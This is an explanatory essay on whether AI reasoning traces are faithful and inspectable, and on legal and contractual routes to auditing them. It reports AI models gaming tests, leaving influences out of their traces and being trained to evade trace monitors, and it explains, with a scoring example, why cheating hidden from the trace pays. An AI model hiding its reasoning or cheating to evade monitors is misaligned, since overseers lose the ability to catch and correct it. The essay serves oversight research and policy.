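In follow-up questions, the models nearly always said that they had noticed the hint. This does not establish that they deliberately omitted it, as Mehta concludes, because the hint was still in the conversation when the follow-up question drew attention to it. When Mehta told models in advance to report any hints, they also reported one in 68 per cent of questions that contained none. Mehta searched for mentions by matching words in the models' visible responses, which do not include the raw trace for closed models such as GPT-5.2.

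Some researchers think the hint test is too strict. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that it wrongly counts incomplete traces as unfaithful, since any short text must leave out most of a model's calculations. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other tests. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, which evaluates AI models, compares the trace to a scratchpad and suggests that it may contain enough information to monitor a model in practice.

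But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful traces on ordinary test questions, without planted hints. One sign it lists is a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and supporting it with different reasoning each time. If a user wants to know whether a stray remark in their question swayed the model, an omission matters whatever researchers call it.

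### When a task needs the trace

People need a scratchpad more for long division than for a question they can answer at once. In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether models likewise rely more on written reasoning for harder problems, using hints that take some working out. Dhoot repeated the experiment in 2026 with 11 models from six families.

One of Dhoot's harder hints numbers the letters from A = 0 and gives the correct option as "(X + D) mod 4", the remainder when X + D is divided by 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, the remainder is 2 and the hint points to C. Models rarely followed hints like this one, and when they did, they wrote out the calculation. When a simple hint gave the answer directly, every model sometimes followed it without disclosing it. GPT-5.5 picked the hinted answer without disclosing the hint 38 percentage points more often than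 it picked that answer when given no hint, while the gap for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was 3 points.

This is encouraging for anyone hoping to catch a model planning something complicated. But Dhoot points out that the models may have ignored the harder hints because they couldn't decode them or were less inclined to use them. Better models also need the scratchpad for fewer tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply multi-digit numbers without writing anything down, which most of the other models could not.

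Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, 2026) found that a trace can leave out an influence even when the model can't do the task without writing a trace. They gave open models descriptions of thyroid patients, and looked at cases where the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the right diagnosis without writing one. Then they removed one fact, such as the patient's sex, and measured how often the model still got the diagnosis right.

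Suppose a model is right in 50 of 100 attempts with the fact and in 40 of 100 without it. At least 10 of the 50 correct answers, or 20 per cent, must then have depended on the fact. For a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, at least 19 per cent of correct answers depended on the patient's sex and at least 24 per cent on a note about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. The traces almost never indicated that either had influenced the diagnosis.

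The two results are compatible. Decoding a hint takes several reasoning steps, whereas a patient's sex can slightly influence many steps without needing any of its own. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become reliable only for influences that need enough reasoning steps of their own. If so, a reader is more likely to find a plan to break into a server in a trace than a prejudice against a loan applicant, which is what the applicant would want to check for. However, the experiment used harmless medical facts and models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so it may not predict how the leading models behave under more harmful influences.

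### What summaries leave out

Most users see a summary of the trace, and the summary can preserve only what the trace contains. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that Claude's hidden traces were about five times as long as the summaries, and that one summary of a mathematics problem covered only the formatting of the answer.

A summary may cut five pages of repeated checking to one without losing anything important, but its omissions add to those already in the trace. If traces mention a hint 25 per cent of the time and summaries keep four of every five mentions, the reader sees the hint 20 per cent of the time. The four-in-five figure is an assumption, because there seems to be no published hint test of the summaries that AI companies show. The companies could easily measure the real figure, because they have both the traces and the summaries.

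### Do people judge answers better?

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether visible reasoning helps people spot wrong answers. They showed high-school graduates R1's answers to hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Unlike the padlock survey, which asked people how far they trusted an unfamiliar shop, this experiment could also test whether their trust was correct.

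About 25 people saw each version.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Explanation defending the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people without informing them. Their figures are slightly more favourable to traces, since people who read one accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, so the trace did not help them catch errors. People shown arguments for and against an answer were best at rejecting wrong answers. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so gaps of a few points could easily be chance.

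When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87 per cent of the time and judged it correctly 56 per cent of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36 per cent of the time and judged it correctly 67 per cent of the time. A confusing trace may therefore have worked as a warning. Participants were also least likely to say that the full trace helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They were most likely to say this about the explanation defending the answer, which a different model had written afterwards. People shown that explanation also accepted wrong answers most often.

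Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) found a similar mismatch in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, where 50 people compared six ways of presenting a model's reasoning, with errors planted in some of the examples. People preferred formats that began with a plan or split the problem into parts, but plain step-by-step reasoning better helped them find the errors. In another experiment, *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning was flawed.

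Participants in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found R1's raw traces harder to understand than summaries of them. Better presentation can help. *ReTrace* (2025) turned traces into diagrams and asked people how much of the reasoning the model had spent checking its work. The typical estimate was off by 14.6 percentage points with the raw text and 0.3 points with the diagrams. The diagrams greatly improved understanding, but readers can understand a trace and still miss a mistake in its reasoning.

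### The case for keeping traces readable

Software can read every trace in full, however long. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on automated monitors, which would read a model's trace and flag signs of misbehaviour so that the company could block an action or have somebody review it. The paper has about 40 authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

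"Chain of Thought Monitorability" gives two reasons to expect that monitoring reasoning traces can catch misbehaviour. On hard tasks, today's models need the trace as working memory, and on easier ones they often write out their reasoning even when they don't have to. Models have written "Let's hack" in a trace before exploiting a flaw in a test. The paper accepts that monitors will miss some misbehaviour and that a harmless-looking trace does not prove a model safe.

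Further training could make traces less readable, and new designs could let models reason in numbers that never become words. Korbak and colleagues therefore want companies to measure how well monitors can use their models' traces, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They make no recommendation about showing traces to the public. Users who saw them might report problems, but their complaints might also push companies to train the traces to "look safe".

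### How training can empty a trace

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a coding model earns one point when its program passes a set of tests. Honest work passes 60 per cent of the time, while rigging the tests succeeds 95 per cent of the time. To discourage rigging, the company has the grader read the trace and deduct half a point whenever it reveals a plan to cheat.

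| What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.60 |
| Cheats and says so in the trace | 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 |
| Cheats and leaves it out of the trace | 0.95 |

The model now scores higher for honest work than for cheating it admits in its trace, as the company intended, but it scores highest when it cheats and leaves that out of the trace. If the grader had ignored the trace, cheating would still have raised the score, but the model would have gained nothing by omitting it, and a monitor could have caught it.

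Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, produced this effect on purpose. They trained a small Qwen model to pass visible tests while evading a monitor that read its trace, after which a monitor caught only 1.4 per cent of its cheating programs. They then trained the model further, rewarding traces that made its output easier to predict, and the monitor caught 37.4 per cent, with few false alarms. So training can make cheating easier to detect again, though most of it still went undetected.

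A model might also disguise its reasoning deliberately, without any such training. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested this in 2026 by giving 13 models instructions about the trace itself, such as writing only in lower-case letters or avoiding certain words. Success rates ranged from 0.1 to 15.4 per cent. Control got worse when models reasoned for longer, and slightly better when OpenAI told them it was monitoring them. The low success rates are reassuring, but avoiding a word is only a proxy for hiding a plan. OpenAI also warns that training pressure can make traces less reliable even if models have little deliberate control over them.

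That pressure can be accidental. OpenAI graded traces by mistake while training some of its GPT-5 models, and reported in May 2026, in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, that a new automated check had found the error. For one of the models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader that saw the traces scored 1.5 per cent of the attempts, according to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by Redwood Research, an outside safety group. Graders had also been able to see traces in 8 per cent of training episodes for three Anthropic models, Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

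Redwood mostly accepted OpenAI's conclusion that the mistake probably did little harm, but it described a kind of damage that the published tests could miss. If a model mentioned a wish for power in one of every thousand affected traces, and the grader marked down only those, training could remove the mentions without changing OpenAI's overall measure of the traces. Redwood thought this kind of damage unlikely, but customers could not have checked because they never saw the raw traces.

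### Asking for pleasanter reasoning

The reader experiments suggest that if consumers took more interest in traces, they would ask for clear, well-organised reasoning that supports the answer. OpenAI hid raw traces partly because this kind of pressure might lead a company to train the trace itself. Even people who rate only a model's answers could add to the pressure if they see the trace. Korbak and colleagues note that the trace may influence their ratings, which companies then use in training.

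A safer option is to leave the trace alone and give the public a separate, friendlier summary. This protects the monitor's evidence, but users have to trust the summary because they can't compare it with the original. Demanding proof that summaries are accurate would do less harm than demanding nicer traces, though it is harder to explain briefly to the public.

Customers also create pressure for shorter traces, even if they never read them, because they want answers quickly and pay for the reasoning by the token. Anwar and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b to reason more briefly and had another model score its traces, out of 4, for completeness and clarity. On a set of hard science questions, the average fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Further training recovered 56 per cent of the loss while keeping 80 per cent of the reduction in length. The fall was modest, but a customer would notice the lower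 bill and probably not the missing steps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that commercial and technical pressures could end this access to models' reasoning.

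## Who could require inspectable AI reasoning

The companies that hide raw reasoning traces from customers already show them to a few outsiders. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, an evaluation group, test their most capable internal models and read the raw traces. The companies took part voluntarily, and any of them could have dropped out without the public knowing. Outsiders can rely on this access only if someone has the power to require it.

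### European law

The EU's AI Act requires companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to document how they built them. Companies that make the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act does not give anyone a right to read a model's reasoning trace.

The European Commission may be able to obtain AI reasoning traces. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to demand documents from providers of general-purpose AI models and, if the documents are not enough, to evaluate the model, with access that can extend to source code. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission can request source code, it can presumably request traces too, but no published decision has tested this. It must also protect trade secrets,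 so the public might learn only its conclusion.

The code of practice that accompanies the Act comes closest to a requirement, though CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as voluntary. Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) agree to give an "adequate" number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the chains of thought where these exist. The company sets the criteria for choosing the evaluators. Signatories must also have outsiders evaluate a model's serious risks, but *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a wiki article, lists exemptions for companies that can show their model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies and for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. Elsewhere the code treats readable reasoning as optional. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025)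 lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning among the measures a company can use to reduce an unacceptable risk.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act. The code doesn't impose any fines itself.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives a separate right to people harmed by a decision based on a high-risk AI system, such as one that scores loan applicants. They can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A lender could write this explanation without seeing the system's reasoning trace.

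The right in Article 86 may not be usable yet either. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, six days before the rules for many high-risk systems were due to apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for those rules. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* stresses that the Act's general starting date did not move, and Article 86 is outside the postponed part, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* identifies as sections 1 to 3 of chapter III. But the rule that decides which systems are high-risk is in section 1, so a lender could argue that the right covers no systems until the end of 2027. The duty to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months is also postponed, and it doesn't mention reasoning.

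Europe's older data-protection law is more useful for now. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to know, in terms she could understand, which of her data the system had used and how. The court said a complex formula would not be enough. Thirty pages of R1's "pseudo-English" would probably fail for the same reason. A clear trace that left out what had influenced the model's decision would be worse, because she would have no reason to doubt it.

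### State laws in America

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, including cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. A developer might well discover such deception by reading the model's reasoning traces, but the state receives a report of the incident and has no general right to see the traces.

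The law lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Who must comply | Highest penalty | Access to raw traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Model makers | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Not mentioned, but the Commission can demand access to the model |
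| EU code of practice | Companies that signed | None of its own | For evaluators the company selects |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Organisations using high-risk systems | Set by each country | No |
| SB 53 | Largest developers | $1 million per violation | No |
| RAISE Act | Largest developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |

### Examiners inside the companies

Outside examiners have gained more access than any regulator. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside OpenAI.

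By the attribution test, consumers had little to do with this. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised similar access in September, after Anthropic had said it would bring in evaluators and after details of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had alarmed the field. Anthropic also cites a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Pressure came from the incident, a competitor's promise and the government within a few months, and nobody can say which of them was enough. The companies could still have refused, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives OpenAI credit because "no one was forcing" it.

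The terms differ a lot. The terms for Anthropic below come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The others come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and from Mowshowitz, who quotes further terms from Apollo.

| Examiner | Access | Right to publish | Company's power to redact |
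|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access like that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Anthropic can't veto findings | Preset categories of sensitive information, which Anthropic applies |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw traces and selected internal tests | Controls its report, but can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
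| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models and training records | Two reports. OpenAI must confirm anything learned from staff, unless Apollo can establish it independently | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Transluce says it does not have the "employee-like" access that Sam Altman had promised. It has to ask for anything beyond the agreed list, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

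Apollo's pilot is the most relevant to reasoning. It will examine four things, including whether a model's trace would reveal that the model was working against its developer's controls. Users can't test this from summaries, and a company has an obvious interest in a reassuring answer. Neither Apollo nor Transluce had reported results by early December.

METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

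Transluce's agreement includes a partial remedy. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report, and Transluce will tell the public what access it asked for and what OpenAI declined. However, if OpenAI redacts too much, Transluce's only recourse is to complain to OpenAI's executives, to the committee and in public.

The examiners also depend on being invited back. METR admits that in its spring assessment it contested only some redactions, to protect its working relationships, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. This suggests that an examiner with a legal right of access would write a somewhat different report. Anthropic aims to propose ways for governments to support embedded evaluators by 15 December 2026.

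### Large customers and gatekeepers

Public bodies buy a lot of software and can put conditions in the contract, but their rules so far don't require vendors to disclose reasoning traces. An executive order of July 2025 requires American federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A vendor can show that it has been open about any ideological judgements by disclosing the model's instructions, specifications or test results. Officials are to avoid demanding model weights or other "sensitive technical data" where practicable, and a company that hides its reasoning traces would surely argue that they fall in that category. A vendor that loses a contract for breaking these terms must pay the cost of removing its system.

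The EU's voluntary model clauses for public buyers of AI come closer. Under them, the supplier helps explain an individual result by naming the key factors behind it and the changes to the input that would have led to a different one. A buyer can test those changes by making them and running the system again, without relying on any explanation the model gives.

Banks have the broadest audit rights. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025 and is meant to keep banks running when a supplier fails. If a technology service supports a critical function, the contract must give the bank and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". A bank that relied on an AI model for lending could try to use this clause to see the model's reasoning traces, though there seem to be no public examples of this.

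Unlike the others, American medical law offers a reward instead of threatening a penalty. Some software that advises doctors is exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, it lets doctors independently review the basis for its recommendations. This gives its makers a strong commercial reason to show how it reaches them. But a list of clinical guidelines might meet the condition without a reasoning trace, and in the exam-question experiment, people accepted wrong answers most often when the answers came with a persuasive explanation.

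The cloud companies that sell access to AI models have shown no sign of pressing for reasoning traces. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through its cloud, and its guide warns developers that trying to extract the raw reasoning may break its acceptable-use rules and lead to suspension. Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI, while Amazon and Google are investors in Anthropic and sell Claude through their clouds. All three have little to gain from making their partners disclose reasoning those partners want to keep hidden.

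Apple has less at stake. In November 2025 it began requiring iPhone apps to get permission before sharing personal data with another company's AI. It could also require developers to disclose whether the reasoning an app displays is a full trace or a summary. But Apple couldn't check these disclosures, and they could become as unreliable as the privacy labels.

### Scorecards, petitions and polls

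Scorecards can embarrass companies only about what they measure. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) asked companies which outside organisations had tested a named model before its release. OpenAI listed the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and said testers had received early versions of its o3 model. A list of testers would be more informative about reasoning if it recorded which testers could read the model's raw reasoning trace.

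Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* is part of an index that scores AI companies on disclosure. It gives OpenAI points for disclosures such as the name of the program that collects web pages for training. The companies' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The researchers changed their criteria between the two years, so the drop doesn't prove that the companies became that much more secretive, but public scoring evidently did not make them disclose more.

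Campaigners have done better when an official could withhold approval that a company needed. California and Delaware had to decide whether to let OpenAI restructure as a public benefit corporation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned over the restructuring, counts 20 concessions that the two states' attorneys general secured before allowing it. The one it considers most important requires directors to think only about the company's mission when making safety and security decisions. An official in that position could just as easily ask for examiners to have access to reasoning traces.

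There seems to have been no petition for raw traces on the scale of the Zoom campaign, and no published poll on whether people want them. Polls on AI transparency usually cover other subjects, such as labelling. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 76 per cent of Americans said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether pictures, videos and text came from AI or from people, but agreeing did not require them to give anything up.

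A company would learn more from a poll on AI reasoning if the question included a price, such as "Would you pay $2 more a month for an assistant that lets you read its full reasoning, if its answers were no better?"

### Turning "show us the reasoning" into a contract

"Show us the reasoning" is a much vaguer demand than the one Zoom's critics made, since a company can meet it with a three-line summary. For example, a county might use a commercial model to recommend whether to approve applications for emergency housing aid, with a caseworker making the final decision. The county's contract could replace that vague demand with these terms.

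| Question | Term in the contract |
|---|---|
| Who gets access? | Two examiners whom the county chooses and pays. The supplier can object only to a conflict of interest or a failed security check |
| To which text? | The full input, the raw trace, the summary the caseworker saw and the recommendation |
| How long does the supplier keep it? | 13 months, because applicants have 12 months to appeal |
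| How do examiners test the summaries? | Each quarter they compare 150 summaries, from cases they pick at random, with the raw traces |
| How do they test the traces? | Each quarter they run 1,000 invented applications twice, changing one fact |
| What happens on failure? | The county publishes the result within 30 days and pays 10 per cent less until the supplier passes. After two failures in a row it can cancel, and applicants get a fresh decision |

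For the summary test, the examiners read each trace and mark every consideration that counted for or against the applicant. They then check that the summary mentions each one. If one summary in 50 leaves out something important, a sample of 150 has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one such summary, compared with 33 per cent for a sample of 20.

But if a single omission meant failure, a careful supplier with one bad summary in 1,000 would still fail in about one of every seven quarters. Allowing one omission reduces that to about one in a hundred, but it also lowers the chance of catching the careless supplier from 95 to 80 per cent. The county should choose between these rules before it sees any results.

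A summary that accurately reports a misleading trace would pass this test, so in the second test the examiners start with the recommendations. They give each invented applicant one surname in the first run and a different one in the second. Models vary from run to run, so some recommendations will change by chance, but those changes should favour each surname about equally often. If 90 recommendations change, with 70 favouring the first surname and 20 the second, the probability of a split that uneven by chance is less than one in a million. The examiners then look for the surname in the traces. If the traces never mention it as a reason, the supplier fails even though every summary matched its trace.

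The county could publish the first two quarters' results without any price cut, so that the supplier can fix honest mistakes first. Chrome also introduced its certificate rule in stages.

The hardest part may be finding a supplier able to sign such a contract. A small company that builds its product on Claude receives only an encrypted copy of the trace, so it can't give anyone a readable one. The contract has to bind the model's maker, and one county is too small a customer to make Anthropic or OpenAI agree. Fifty counties buying together might be able to, or a state could write the same terms into law. Otherwise the county could use an open-weight model and keep the traces itself, though the model would probably perform worse.

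### Trade secrets, privacy and pressure on the trace

A model maker would first object that traces are trade secrets. Disclosing only a small number would not protect them, since *s1* improved a model with only 1,000 traces and the county's examiners would generate 2,000 every quarter. The best reply is to control where people read the traces. Examiners can work on the supplier's machines and leave with their counts and notes but no copies. METR, Apollo and Transluce all do some form of this. In the Austrian credit case, the European court handled the same objection by having companies submit disputed secrets to a judge or regulator, who weighs them against the individual's right to know. Neither arrangement helps members of the public who want to see the evidence themselves.

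Keeping traces also means keeping what people typed. An application for housing aid may mention violence at home or an illness, and a trace can repeat all of it and add the model's guesses. This doesn't matter for the surname test, because its applicants are invented. The summary test needs real cases, since invented ones can't show what a caseworker read about a particular person. The county already has to keep the application until the appeal period ends, so the trace adds to an existing file, and the examiners can work from copies without names and addresses. Keeping traces from a consumer chatbot would be harder to justify, because people tell it things that no public body would otherwise hold. A demand for those traces should probably rely on test questions or on users who volunteer.

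The most serious objection is that inspection could make traces less reliable, because a supplier penalised for traces that show bad reasoning might train its model to hide it. The contract therefore penalises a summary that differs from its trace, or a recommendation that changes with a surname, but never the content of a trace. It should also forbid the supplier to let any grader see traces during training. Examiners can't verify that from the county's side, and OpenAI took some time to notice that it had made this mistake itself, so they would also need to see training records. OpenAI has agreed to show Apollo some of its records, which suggests that the request is reasonable, although no customer seems to have obtained such access.
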